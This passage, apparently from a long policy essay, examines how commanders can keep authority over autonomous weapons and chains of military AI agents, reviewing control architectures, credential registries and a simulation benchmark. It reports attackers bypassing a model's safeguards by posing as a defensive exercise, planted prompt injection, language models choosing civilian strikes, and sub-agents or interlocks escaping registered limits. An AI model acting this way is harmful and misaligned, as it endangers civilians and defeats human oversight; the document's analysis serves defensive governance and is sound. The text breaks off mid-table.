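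The clearest examples are the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which defend ships against incoming missiles. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without AI. Operators set limits for speed and angle of approach and switch the gun on. It then fires at anything within those limits, including a friendly object, unless an operator switches it off. Few people object, because the guns are a last resort against objects too fast for a human to react to in time.

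The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that control before activation does not show that control is unnecessary afterwards. A person may program a weapon to attack enemy fighters, but the weapon later picks which individual to attack. Schraagen replies that if a weapon behaves in ways its commander did not expect, the testing was inadequate and the army should not use it.

His own chapter weakens this reply. He warns that self-driving cars that performed well in demonstrations failed in ordinary traffic, that war is harder still, and that commanders will have to decide with fundamentally incomplete knowledge. Testing can show how a weapon behaves in foreseen conditions, but not whether people will walk into the target area ten minutes after launch.

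Schraagen also uses a Tomahawk missile fired at a particular building as an example of sound human control. Following Cummings, he argues that planners with time are less likely to make mistakes than operators under pressure. The strike on the school in Minab was also a Tomahawk fired at a particular building. Planners may still make fewer mistakes on average, but the quality of control in advance depends on the last check of the facts. For moving and newly discovered targets, Cummings proposes certifying a weapon only if rigorous tests show that it performs better than humans in similar circumstances.

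### The Ranger's mistake

Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts that the platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

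Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. Software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped him that day. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little ambiguity. But in close ground combat, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he holds that no amount of data or computing power will replace a person's judgement about which it is.

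The incident does not prove that last claim. A human with excellent training misjudged the situation, and a single case cannot show how often a machine would have done the same. The incident is better evidence about accountability, because within moments the platoon had a named person who knew what he had been told, could explain why he believed it, and accepted the blame. An army that delegates such a decision to a machine has to find someone else to answer for it, probably someone further away who can explain less.

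### Which cases divide the two camps

Supporters of control and supporters of command agree on more than their slogans suggest. Both want tested machines, trained commanders and clear limits. They also reject unthinking approval and hold people responsible for the result. Most would let a ship's gun shoot down a missile automatically, and hardly anyone objects to a drone choosing its own route home.

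The sources disagree about attacks where people may be the target or close to it, and where the facts can change after the last human decision. As Devitt reports, the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that select and attack people, and wants effective supervision with timely deactivation for all other autonomous weapons. Devitt takes no position on particular weapons, but argues that any justified use should be backed by a directive. Schraagen would permit such attacks if testing and mission limits were good enough.

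Suppose the captain's drone is armed, its link has failed, and a vehicle that looks like a launcher is approaching the bridge. Ramos would not let it fire. Hepworth and colleagues' approach might, if her intent and the drone's certification covered the case. But the brigade may have opened the road to refugees that morning, and no message about it can reach the drone. The captain could lose the bridge and some of her soldiers if the drone holds fire, but firing could kill a family under an order she would have withdrawn. Her permission to fire should therefore expire when the link fails, or soon enough afterwards that she can still vouch for what is on the road.

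## Can a commander's authority be built into the software?

A permission to fire that expires when the radio link fails is useful only if something on board the drone enforces that limit. Three proposals from 2026 would build such limits into military software. They use different methods, but all are based on the view that having a person approve the last step isn't enough to keep authority safe.

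### Why the last approval comes too late

Suppose the captain at the bridge has two drones. Overnight, planning software sends both to the eastern road, because most of last week's launchers came that way. The software ranks the targets they find, drops any with a confidence below 0.7, and pairs the top target with the artillery battery that can fire soonest. The captain sees only that target and that battery, and she can approve or refuse the strike. She can't choose the western road, the fourth target or a slower battery, because she never learns that they were options.

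In a May 2026 essay for Breaking Defense, *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University call reliance on a final human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that algorithms may have positioned forces and prioritised targets before a human is asked to approve. For a similar reason, CSIS wants to extend the definition of autonomous weapons to the software that selects targets.

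Having a person approve every step is no solution either. In a June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, describes autonomous systems that make hundreds of small decisions in sequence every minute. At 200 a minute, a person would have 0.3 seconds to approve each one.

### SYNTHComm: authority as a filter

As an alternative, Annett and Giordano proposed a command model called Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm) alongside their five levels of autonomy. It translates a commander's orders into limits and weights that act on the software continuously, so the software doesn't have to stop and wait for an answer.

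The May essay borrows its mathematics from signal processing, in which engineers describe a sound by how much of it is low-pitched and how much is high-pitched. A(f) describes the software's behaviour in the same way, where the frequency f is how often a part of that behaviour changes. The commander's intent, policy limits and long-term aims change slowly. Reactions to local conditions and sudden opportunities change fast. The weighting W(f) determines how strongly each part may affect what the system does, and S(f) is the governed behaviour that results. In signal processing, applying a weighting means multiplying:

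S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

The equaliser on a stereo works like this when it turns down the treble and leaves the bass alone.

For example, a drone patrols the captain's road in a twenty-minute loop. The loop is the slow part of its behaviour, and it carries out her intent to keep the road in view. Whenever a vehicle appears, the tracking software adds the fast part, a detour of up to 400 metres off the loop for a closer look. In open country, the captain sets the weights on both parts to 1, and the drone makes the full detour. Near the village, she leaves the slow weight at 1 and sets the fast weight to 0.25, so the drone strays at most 100 metres. The weights let her control how far the drone strays without approving each turn.

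Annett and Giordano are working on using fuzzy logic for this. Ordinary logic treats the drone as either near the village or not, but in fuzzy logic a drone one kilometre away might be "near" to a degree of 0.5. The software would then blend the two fast weights, 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625, and allow a detour of 250 metres. The limit tightens gradually as the drone approaches the village.

The idea suits a flight path because engineers can measure how quickly a path changes. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision. A drone may fire once in a mission, and a single abrupt event has no single frequency because its signal spreads across the whole spectrum. A weapon also cannot carry out a quarter of a missile launch. A designer could decide that a weight of 0.25 means "fire only on stronger evidence", but somebody would then have to choose that threshold.

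How often an input changes is also a poor guide to how much authority it should have. When the brigade opens the road to refugees, its order is sudden and should override everything else. Nobody had changed the label "naval base" on the school in Minab for ten years. A filter that preserved slow components and damped fast ones would have kept the label and could weaken the brigade's order. A designer could give such orders a special weight, but the system would then be sorting inputs by importance instead of frequency.

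The essay also defines its symbols in two ways. In the text, A(f) is the software's activity and S(f) is its behaviour after weighting. In the diagram's caption, A(f) is autonomy, S(f) is supervisory constraints and f is variation in operational conditions. An inspector would have to know which meaning of S(f) applies, because they would check behaviour in the log of what the drone did, but constraints in the settings somebody chose beforehand. The essay credits SYNTHComm with a "measurable control surface" but reports no experiment with either version.

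SYNTHComm has also changed between publications. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) describes an early version that requires immediate human evaluation and approval whenever a system designates or engages a target. Annett and Giordano accepted the delay for the sake of better discernment. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), authority can move between positions in, on and "near" the loop as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. People near the loop influence how the software frames a problem and which thresholds it uses.

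In April 2026, Annett and Giordano listed mandatory human checkpoints among SYNTHComm's mechanisms. In May, they described control that emerges from shaping the space of decisions "rather than through discrete commands". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile because a mandatory checkpoint is a discrete intervention. Both could apply if weights governed movement and sensing while checkpoints governed the use of force, but the May essay does not make this distinction.

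Later publications state the principle more broadly. In *AI Versus AI* (2026), Annett and Giordano present SYNTHComm as a synthesis of human cognition and AI. In a September handbook chapter, they hold that human intent, accountability and responsibility remain primary. Both statements fit either version.

### A dial for the commander

An older American design shows what fuzzy logic could do for a targeting staff. In about 2022, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a controller that decides how much human checking each target gets. One input is the AI's confidence, from 0 to 100. The other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets on a dial. The calculation has four steps:

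1. The dial stands at 33, which counts as half "low" and half "moderate". The AI's confidence is 66, which counts as half "moderate" and half "high".
2. These halves combine in four ways, so four rules apply, each with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
3. Each rule prescribes a level of human involvement: 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate, 1 for maximum. Suppose the four rules prescribe 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5. The average is 0.5.
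4. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum. This target gets moderate involvement, so a person inspects the AI's work if its confidence or its risk assessment misses a strict threshold.

Now suppose the commander turns the dial up to 66, and the applicable rules prescribe 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The average falls to 0.125, and nobody has to check anything before the final authorisation, which a person must always give under this design.

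The dial helps accountability because a log can record who turned it, when and how far. The other input, the classifier's score, is more of a problem. Lowrance and colleagues treat it as the probability that the classifier is right, so an inflated score like Building 41's could exempt a target from human checks. Minimum involvement also leaves people with only the last approval, the arrangement that Annett and Giordano reject. Lowrance and colleagues left experiments to future work.

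### Oktenli's check at the point of action

Oktenli would restrict the actions an AI can trigger, without changing its internal workings. One reason is that attackers can use prompts to bypass a model's own safeguards. In November 2025 an AI company disclosed that state-linked attackers had used its model for most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations, after presenting the task as an authorised defensive exercise.

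Language models are especially exposed to this. Freestone explains in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, that they receive instructions and data both as ordinary text. A model reading a document may therefore follow a sentence that an enemy planted there as an order.

Oktenli's design has three parts:

1. A mechanism outside the AI decides whether an action is authorised, preferably with the help of hardware that the AI doesn't control. The AI can propose a strike but cannot release the weapon.
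2. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits for a limited time. If the authorisation has not arrived by then, it aborts.
3. The system's freedom depends on what the action would affect. It may collect more sensor data by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure needs an explicit yes from a person.

Each proposed action leads to one of four outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort. An example is a loitering munition circling north of the captain's bridge.

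| Time | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The software proposes to fly two kilometres west for a better view | Act: the move is reversible and endangers nobody |
| 14:06 | It classifies a vehicle 600 metres from a clinic as a launcher and proposes a strike | Hand to a human: the captain receives the request with the film and the map |
| 14:06 to 14:07 | The captain asks the brigade whether the clinic is open | Hold: the munition circles for at most 60 seconds |
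| 14:07 | The brigade has not replied, and the captain has not said yes | Abort: the warhead stays safe and the munition flies to a recovery point |

If the captain had said yes after 30 seconds, the mechanism would have needed to repeat its check, because a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in that time and could have reached the clinic's gate.

The rule about stakes needs more detail. Oktenli gives a strike near protected infrastructure as an example of one that requires a person, which leaves open whether the munition could attack a lone launcher in an empty area by itself. No strike is reversible, so a cautious army would send every strike to a human.

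This design is the easiest of the three to test. Instructors can cut the radio link, feed the model a false order or delay the approval, and see whether the weapon stays safe. They can do this even if the supplier keeps the model secret, because the mechanism doesn't need access to the model's inner workings.

The mechanism protects against a manipulated model much better than against a wrong map. It can account for a clinic 600 metres away only if its map shows the clinic. At Minab, it would presumably have found a valid approval for a listed naval target and released the missile.

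The mechanism also does little to stop a series of harmless steps from adding up to serious harm, a problem Oktenli himself raises. Suppose the munition makes five reversible moves without approval and uses up most of its battery. When it finds the launcher, the captain has one minute to decide before the munition can no longer reach the target. The mechanism permitted each move, but together the moves took away her time to think. To prevent this, it would have to track what earlier moves have used up and involve her sooner. Oktenli has since turned to planning software in *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?* (2026), beginning with a report that a brigade's supply route may be impassable.

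Officers may also receive more requests than they can answer. If a brigade has 40 munitions in the air and each sends one request every ten minutes, its officers receive 240 an hour. Four officers who spend two minutes on each can answer 120, and the other half end in an abort. Commanders would soon want to let the munitions do more without approval. According to The Cove's *Burak Oktenli* page, he has argued elsewhere that alert systems should rank warnings by their consequences for the mission rather than by how unusual the data look. Ranking requests in a similar way would at least get the most important ones answered.

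### When inaction kills

Defaulting to inaction can also get people killed. Lowrance and colleagues mention final protective fires, the shelling that a unit calls for when the enemy is about to overrun it. If the munition aborts because nobody has answered, soldiers who could have lived may die. An enemy who learns of the default can also disarm the brigade by jamming its radios.

A commander can partly solve this problem by giving authority in advance, because the system aborts only if authority is missing. The captain might check that a strip of ground in front of her position is empty of civilians and then permit strikes only there, for the next twenty minutes. The signed directives in *Meaningful human command* could record this. Jamming would not cancel the permission, but it would stop the captain from withdrawing it, so the period has to be short.

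A default of inaction also counteracts the human tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on this tendency. A munition that aborts can also often return an hour later.

That argument fails for a ship with a missile seconds away. The navy can't try again later, and the gun's target is usually a missile with nobody on board. A navy can therefore reasonably choose the opposite default for such guns. Whoever chooses a default decides who bears the risk when communications fail, so a named commander should make that choice for each type of weapon and mission.

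### The supplier's share of authority

Suppose the company behind the captain's targeting software updates its model overnight, and the new version no longer assesses vehicles near medical buildings. In the morning her list is empty, and she can't tell whether there are no launchers or the model has left them out. Her authority to approve or refuse is formally unchanged, but an engineer outside the chain of command has changed which targets she can decide on.

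Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call what the state has lost here "decision sovereignty". They define it as control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, which model receives which task, when versions change, where the limits on use lie, what the logs record, and who gives final approval. A supplier can weaken this control without any ill intent, and they describe five ways in which it happens:

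- The supplier builds refusals or restrictions on use into the model or the contract.
- An update changes the model's errors or the requests it will handle.
- The supplier can suspend, narrow or reprice access, which gives it bargaining power even if it never does so.
- Only the supplier can see why the model refused a request or altered an answer.
- Staff gradually adapt their expectations to whatever the model does well.

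Their main example is the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which supplied Claude for use in Maven. According to press reports they cite, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about restrictions on using its models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued in March.

Wei and Shu propose to put a layer of state-owned software between the supplier's models and the people who decide. The models deliver structured assessments, never commands. The state's layer chooses the model for each task, applies the state's own rules, sends the result to a reviewer and keeps the log. They want four properties to protect human authority:

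1. Outputs are contestable, so staff can reject one without bringing the work to a halt.
2. They are traceable to a model, a version, the data and the rules that shaped them.
3. Ambiguous or serious cases escalate automatically to a higher level.
4. No output executes itself, which means that a model's answer can never directly trigger the use of force.

The models also have to be replaceable. Wei and Shu would ask of every system whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. They partly disagree with Oktenli about systems that shut down when their model is missing. Such a system may be safe, but they consider it brittle unless the army has a replacement or a simpler way of working.

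A common format does not by itself make a model easy to replace. Two models can both report "0.9" without the number meaning the same thing, so the state's layer may need a new threshold after every exchange. The models may also flag different targets. Suppose each flags 100 of 1,000 buildings, and 70 of them are the same. Whether each of the other 60 buildings comes under suspicion then depends on which supplier won the contract. An army would have to test the new model on old cases before relying on it.

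Complete control over its software also does not necessarily make a state more accountable. The supplier's restrictions can be a nuisance to a commander, but they are one of the few limits on military AI that come from outside the armed forces. Wei and Shu take no side on whether Anthropic's limits were right, but their design would let the state remove such limits and keep all the logs to itself. That is a reasonable trade-off for placing decisions about war with officials whom a parliament can question, but only if the parliament has enough information to question them.

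Wei and Shu's framework is conceptual, and they report no experiment. It is a public version of a method called the Energetic Paradigm, whose internal workings they withhold as trade secrets. An army that bought the undisclosed version might come to depend on a new supplier.

The proposal has a practical advantage for alliances because allies would not need the same models, only compatible ways to exchange data histories, limits, logs and approvals. In *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence*, Oktenli likewise wants allied machines to carry authority that is legible, compatible and reversible. Exchanging limits in this way would have let the officer at 2.47 am see which ones the ally's model had applied.

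### Whom each proposal would name

Imagine that the munition at the bridge strikes a delivery van and kills its driver. Each proposal would send an investigator to different people.

| Proposal | Who answers for the strike | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTHComm | The designers, commanders and field supervisors who shaped and ran the system | Who answers for a particular weight |
| Oktenli's check | The commander or operator who authorised the strike | Who answers for the map and for the categories of stakes |
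| Decision sovereignty | The state, through the person or institution it authorised to approve | Which person, if an institution approved |

Under SYNTHComm, the investigator might find that the fast weight was too high near the clinic. In the 2025 version, designers write the basic logic, commanders set the mission's limits, and field supervisors can override or halt the system. The May essay extends responsibility to the architecture that produces decisions. People far from the strike should answer for their part, but the many hands problem returns because a weight may combine a designer's default, a commander's adjustment and an automatic response to the situation.

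Oktenli's check makes it clearest who authorized the weapon to fire, because it cannot fire until someone with authority approves. That person may be the captain, who had 60 seconds and a map that someone else had drawn. If the investigation ended with her, she would become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

Wei and Shu let either a designated human or an institution give approval, so a log could satisfy their design while recording the approver only as "operations cell". They do draw attention to people who get little attention in the other two proposals, such as the official who accepted the supplier's update without testing it.

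An army could treat every important setting as an order. A weight, a waiting time, a category of stakes or a model version would take effect only after a named officer signed it, and it would expire on a set date. The investigator could then question both the captain and the officer who approved the 60-second waiting time.

### Can intent and proportionality become constraints?

All of this requires someone to write down what the commander wants in a form that a machine can apply. Freestone doubts that the words of an order are enough, because human language relies heavily on context and commanders leave out what everyone already knows, such as the wish to avoid casualties. Neither a machine nor a person can extract this implicit intent from the order alone.

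Armies have struggled with vague orders since long before computers. Freestone mentions the Charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, where such orders led to disaster. Militaries now use fixed formats, standard vocabulary and readback, in which the receiver repeats the order. They have also tried to develop "battle management languages" precise enough for computers to interpret. Freestone finds that no such language yet works both for communication between people and for commanding machines.

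Suppose the captain orders: "Stop launchers from reaching the bridge, but keep the village safe." Engineers might translate this into four conditions:

- The target is a launcher, with a confidence of at least 0.9.
- It is heading for the bridge.
- It is at least 500 metres from any house.
- The time is before 18:00.

The translation is precise but loses some of her meaning. All four conditions can hold even if villagers are working in a field 700 metres from the nearest house, or if the enemy has already destroyed the bridge and there is no longer any reason to attack. A sergeant would notice both problems without being told.

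Adding conditions helps with every case that someone foresees, but 20 yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), too many for any staff to examine. A language model trained on general knowledge could fill some of the gaps. Its output would probably reflect the captain's wish to spare farm workers, but it could not reflect what she and her sergeant agreed the night before unless someone included that in the input.

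Proportionality is harder still. In 2025, Annett and Giordano wrote that the ability to assess it exists only in human reasoning. Yet the weighting function in their May essay is supposed to encode acceptable risk, which seems to hand part of that assessment to the software. To see what encoding it would involve, suppose engineers write the rule as

H ≤ k × M

where H is the expected number of civilian deaths, M is the military advantage on a scale from 0 to 10, and k is the exchange rate between them. With k = 0.3, a launcher worth 10 would justify up to three expected deaths. If the brigade is withdrawing across the bridge, though, the launcher may be worth 10 at noon and 1 at two o'clock, when the last troops have crossed. The law supplies no value for k at all. Whoever chose the two numbers made the judgement about proportionality, perhaps months before anyone had seen this launcher.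 The formula carries out that judgement quickly and consistently, but does not replace it.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* notes that existing rules were developed for human operators. That is a reason to encode the circumstances of an attack rather than the legal conclusion. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the relevant question is under what conditions commanders must take greater care, not the technology as such. It rejects a blanket ban on autonomous weapons but accepts that the law limits when and where forces may use them. Software can apply many such limits, for example by blocking a strike in a protected area, after a permission has expired, or within 500 metres of houses on its map. A person still has to decide whether a strike that passes all these checks is proportionate.

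Armies could adapt the practice of readback to check intent. The software could show the captain what it would do in particular cases, such as a launcher whose crew has raised a white flag, one beside refugees who have stopped in a field, or one approaching a bridge that no longer exists. This would tell her more than repeating the four conditions, which sound correct. If the munition would attack in the last case, she would see that the conditions leave out her purpose and could have them changed before the launch. Twenty such cases would take her perhaps half an hour, and her signed answers would give an investigator better evidence of what she intended than the order would.

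## How can authority be traced through a chain of AI agents?

The captain's signed answers would show what she wanted a single munition to do, but they would show less if a program turned her order into orders for other programs. The program might turn "Find out whether launchers are heading for the bridge" into one instruction to a drone, another to a radar and a third to software that searches intercepted radio messages. If the result is a strike on a delivery van, an investigator has to trace the captain's order through instructions that no person wrote.

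### What language-model agents add

An AI agent chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. In an agent that runs on a language model, the model reads a goal written in plain language, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, and checks the results. It repeats this cycle until the results appear to satisfy the goal. An agent that assigns tasks to other agents is called an orchestrator.

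Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, names four features that make such agents attractive for combining battlefield data:

- Initiative: the agent can move a sensor or switch to another source without asking an operator.
- Interpretation: it can compare drone footage, a voice message and a partly censored intelligence report, although nobody has put them into a common format.
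- Goal-directedness: it divides a broad order, such as keeping control of the air over a sector, into smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears.
- Memory: it uses earlier results, such as where a sensor worked well, to choose which data to trust now.

Older software could do little of this unless engineers had foreseen the situation. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says during an operation that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. An agent could then search every camera feed for the colour of the hostage's clothes, even though nobody had programmed that search.

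It is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a command platform from the American company Anduril, has one at its core. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its Defense Innovation Unit has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

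*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, warns that agents can get worse over long tasks because their errors build up. For example, if each step has an independent 98% chance of being right, a 20-step task has about a 67% chance of being error-free (0.98²⁰). The proposal therefore recommends checks during the task and a limit on how long an agent may work unsupervised.

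### Who made the judgement?

Davidovic argues that these agents take over judgements of fact and value that people used to make. Suppose one camera shows someone standing near the truck and another doesn't. The agent passes on only the second feed, so the captain sees no one there. If the agent also keeps its only drone over the road instead of sending it to look for people in the village, it has weighed the search for launchers against the safety of civilians. The captain then decides whether to fire using only the evidence the agent selected.

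Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith, and the suspect turns out to be innocent. In her view, the officer determined the outcome.

Ordinary fusion software also discards evidence before a commander sees it, but engineers set its thresholds in advance and testers can examine them. An agent may leave out different things each time. The comparison with the police officer is imperfect because a prosecutor can demand the whole file and a court can punish an officer who hides part of it. An army could let the captain open the reports the agent dropped, but she would have no time to read thousands of them, and punishing the agent would achieve nothing.

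Davidovic answers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they build and test an agent. She agrees, but argues that neither their intentions nor the commander's are enough to explain what the agent does in a particular battle. The second is that a person could supervise the agent. She replies that a person cannot supervise an agent that processes thousands of data streams, so another AI would have to do it, which raises the same problem again. The third is that a person still makes the final decision. She replies, much as Annett and Giordano do, that this approval comes too late.

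She concludes that armies cannot justify using such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations under current or foreseeable conditions. This implies a ban, but she considers one unrealistic, so she wants armies to stop treating nominal human approval as a safeguard, develop better tests, add technical checks that do not depend on a language model, and specify what the human is still judging. For example, an approval form could read "I have checked that nobody is near the truck" instead of "approved".

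Davidovic's argument is strongest if everything the commander sees comes through the agent. A commander who also has live drone video that the agent did not select can use it to challenge the agent's account. The argument is therefore a good reason to require independent evidence, but a weaker reason to reject every use of agents in data fusion.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects the idea that agents acquire any agency of their own. It describes their work as "unsupervised execution, not autonomy" and holds that accountability "does not migrate" to them. Instead, it argues, the delay between a task's execution and human oversight grows. Both positions can be right, because a machine may in practice make a decision for which a person is still accountable. Officers then have to explain judgements they never made, so they need a record of who allowed the machine to make them.

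### What language models chose in a simulated conflict

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how language models choose targets. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024), Meta's Llama 3.1 (July 2024) and Google's Gemini 2.5 (spring 2025). These models are now about one and a half to two and a half years old, so the results do not show how current models would behave.

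In each simulation, a single model played all six countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds hit military targets and five hit civilian ones, such as hospitals and refugee camps. The other five hit "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which an army may lawfully attack only in some circumstances. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each model, with ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

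The benchmark counts strikes on civilian and dual-use targets and assigns each strike an expected number of deaths, averaged from three real attacks of the same kind: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Drinkall used these figures to calculate the average harm per strike and the worst strike in each simulation.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
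| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. The models hardly differed in dual-use strikes, and the region had little effect on most measures. Across all models, average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

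Gemini averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, but all 27 of these strikes occurred in five of its 30 simulations. Llama's 104 occurred in 20. Both models therefore averaged a little over five civilian strikes in the simulations that had any, and they differed mainly in how often such attacks began. An officer who sees an agent propose one attack on a hospital should suspend the agent and examine its earlier proposals, because more may follow.

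Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The estimates of deaths are rough, and nobody reviewed the models' choices the way a military staff would. The benchmark therefore cannot predict how many unlawful strikes an army would carry out, but it supports Drinkall's conclusion that choosing a model for military planning also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

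*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) suggests that the right model for a role depends on how much authority the role carries. In the study, teams of language models defended a simulated perimeter. When the researchers gave a cheap model more authority over how the team scored its tasks, the rate at which intruders got through rose by 38 percentage points. A near-frontier model with high authority did about as well as the cheap model with low authority. Intruders disguised as birds fooled both models, and a one-sentence warning restored only the stronger model's performance. An officer who approves a model should therefore sign for its role as well as the model itself, since a model that works well as one drone's assistant may be a poor orchestrator.

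### Registering agents and their authority

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a way to connect every agent to someone who can answer for it. Their *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which is meant for companies and governments in general but has a version for defence. It works as follows:

1. A registry lists each AI system and ties it to a legal person, which can be an organisation. For military systems, this is the defence department.
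2. A signed mandate names a human, the Accountable Officer whom Australian defence policy requires, and states what authority that officer has delegated.
3. Each delegation creates a digital credential. It can never permit more than the credential from which it derives, so authority stays the same or shrinks at every step.
4. Before the agent acts, software called a "legal interlock" compares the action with the mandate. It allows the action, denies it, refers it to a named person, or forwards it to a central system that has the missing information.

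Under common law, someone authorised to act for another person may not pass that authority on without that person's permission. The rule protects that person's choice of whose judgement to rely on. Blycha and colleagues point out that it does not bind a program, because a program is not an agent in the legal sense. But they think the reason behind the rule may apply even more strongly to programs, which can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them. AULA therefore requires the mandate to state, before any sub-agent exists, whether an agent may create others, how many, for how long, and whether those may create more.

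The mission plan is the main instrument for a military operation. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with rules that a machine can apply. Each rule states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and what notice the system must give. When the commander approves the plan, the approval covers both the order and the rules, and records the commander as the person who set the limits. The plan can also require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer before certain attacks.

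Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Four of its rules run on a chip inside the drone, which blocks any manoeuvre outside the plan even without a radio link. Two more run on the central system once the link returns. Like the advance directives in Devitt's *Meaningful human command*, the plan sets out decisions before contact is lost, but here hardware enforces them.

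### When the orchestrator is lost

AULA's list of defence risks includes an orchestrator that creates sub-agents and is then lost. Suppose Colonel Reyes, who commands the captain's brigade, approves a plan for watching the roads to the bridge. Under the plan, the orchestrator may create three sub-agents, the sub-agents may not create any of their own, and none of the four agents may fire.

| Agent | What its credential permits | Expires |
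|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Watch both roads, propose targets, create three sub-agents | 18:00 |
| East | Fly a drone over the eastern road | 16:00 |
| West | Fly a drone over the western road | 16:00 |
| Radio | Search intercepted messages and propose targets | 18:00 |

At 14:40 a shell destroys the vehicle carrying the orchestrator. The sub-agents keep working because each has its own credential. The registry lists each of them under the orchestrator, so an investigator can still trace their actions back to Colonel Reyes.

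At 14:50 Radio finds a message about a "delivery" at the bridge and tries to create another agent to follow the sender's phone. Its interlock blocks this because the plan does not permit another level of agents. Radio's credential still allows it to propose the sender's van as a target.

At 15:00 Reyes revokes the orchestrator's authority, which also cancels every credential derived from it. East and Radio stop as soon as the message arrives. West has lost its link and may keep flying until its credential expires at 16:00. The expiry time limits how long a disconnected agent can keep acting on cancelled authority. If credentials lasted 15 minutes, West would have stopped much sooner, but a short burst of jamming could then end the patrol.

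Somebody also has to notice the loss. AULA can require an agent to check in with the central system at set intervals, and can restrict or end the agent's authority if it misses a check-in. The record would then show that the orchestrator had missed a check-in, but Reyes took 20 minutes to act. The plan should name the officer who has to watch for missed check-ins.

Suppose that before it was destroyed, the orchestrator had told Radio that "delivery" was enemy code for rockets. Radio's proposal stayed within its limits, every check passed, and the captain ordered artillery fire on the van. The credentials show who gave Radio its authority, but not why it mistook a driver for a rocket crew. The explanation was in the orchestrator's message, but AULA records the content of such messages only if the instruments require it. A military plan should therefore always require it and have the copies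 stored away from the orchestrator.

### What AULA leaves to people

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge limits for defence use. An interlock can block an attack outside the plan, but the commander and the legal officer still have to judge distinction and proportionality. A new weapon still needs a legal review. A drone without a link applies the last version of the rules it received. They leave the details of lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

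Some of the general limitations are just as important in war. The record shows who approved an action without thinking but does not prevent such approvals. Badly drafted rules can do more harm than no rules. If an orchestrator creates a sub-agent outside the registered channel, the sub-agent gets no credential and the limits do not bind it. Systems that check credentials will reject it, but an older radio or gun that does not check them may accept its commands. An interlock could also forge or suppress its own records, and Blycha and colleagues have not yet published a full analysis of such threats.

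### Measuring whether the commander is still in control

An agent can hold a valid credential and still fail to do what its commander wants. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, which is meant to detect such failures during a mission. It measures six kinds of failure, each on a scale from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). The values below come from the 28th minute of a fictional mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing.

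| What goes wrong | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an order | Match between the intended and the actual interpretation | 0.91 |
| It accepts a correction but hardly changes its behaviour | Actual change divided by intended change, compared with a target | 0.67 |
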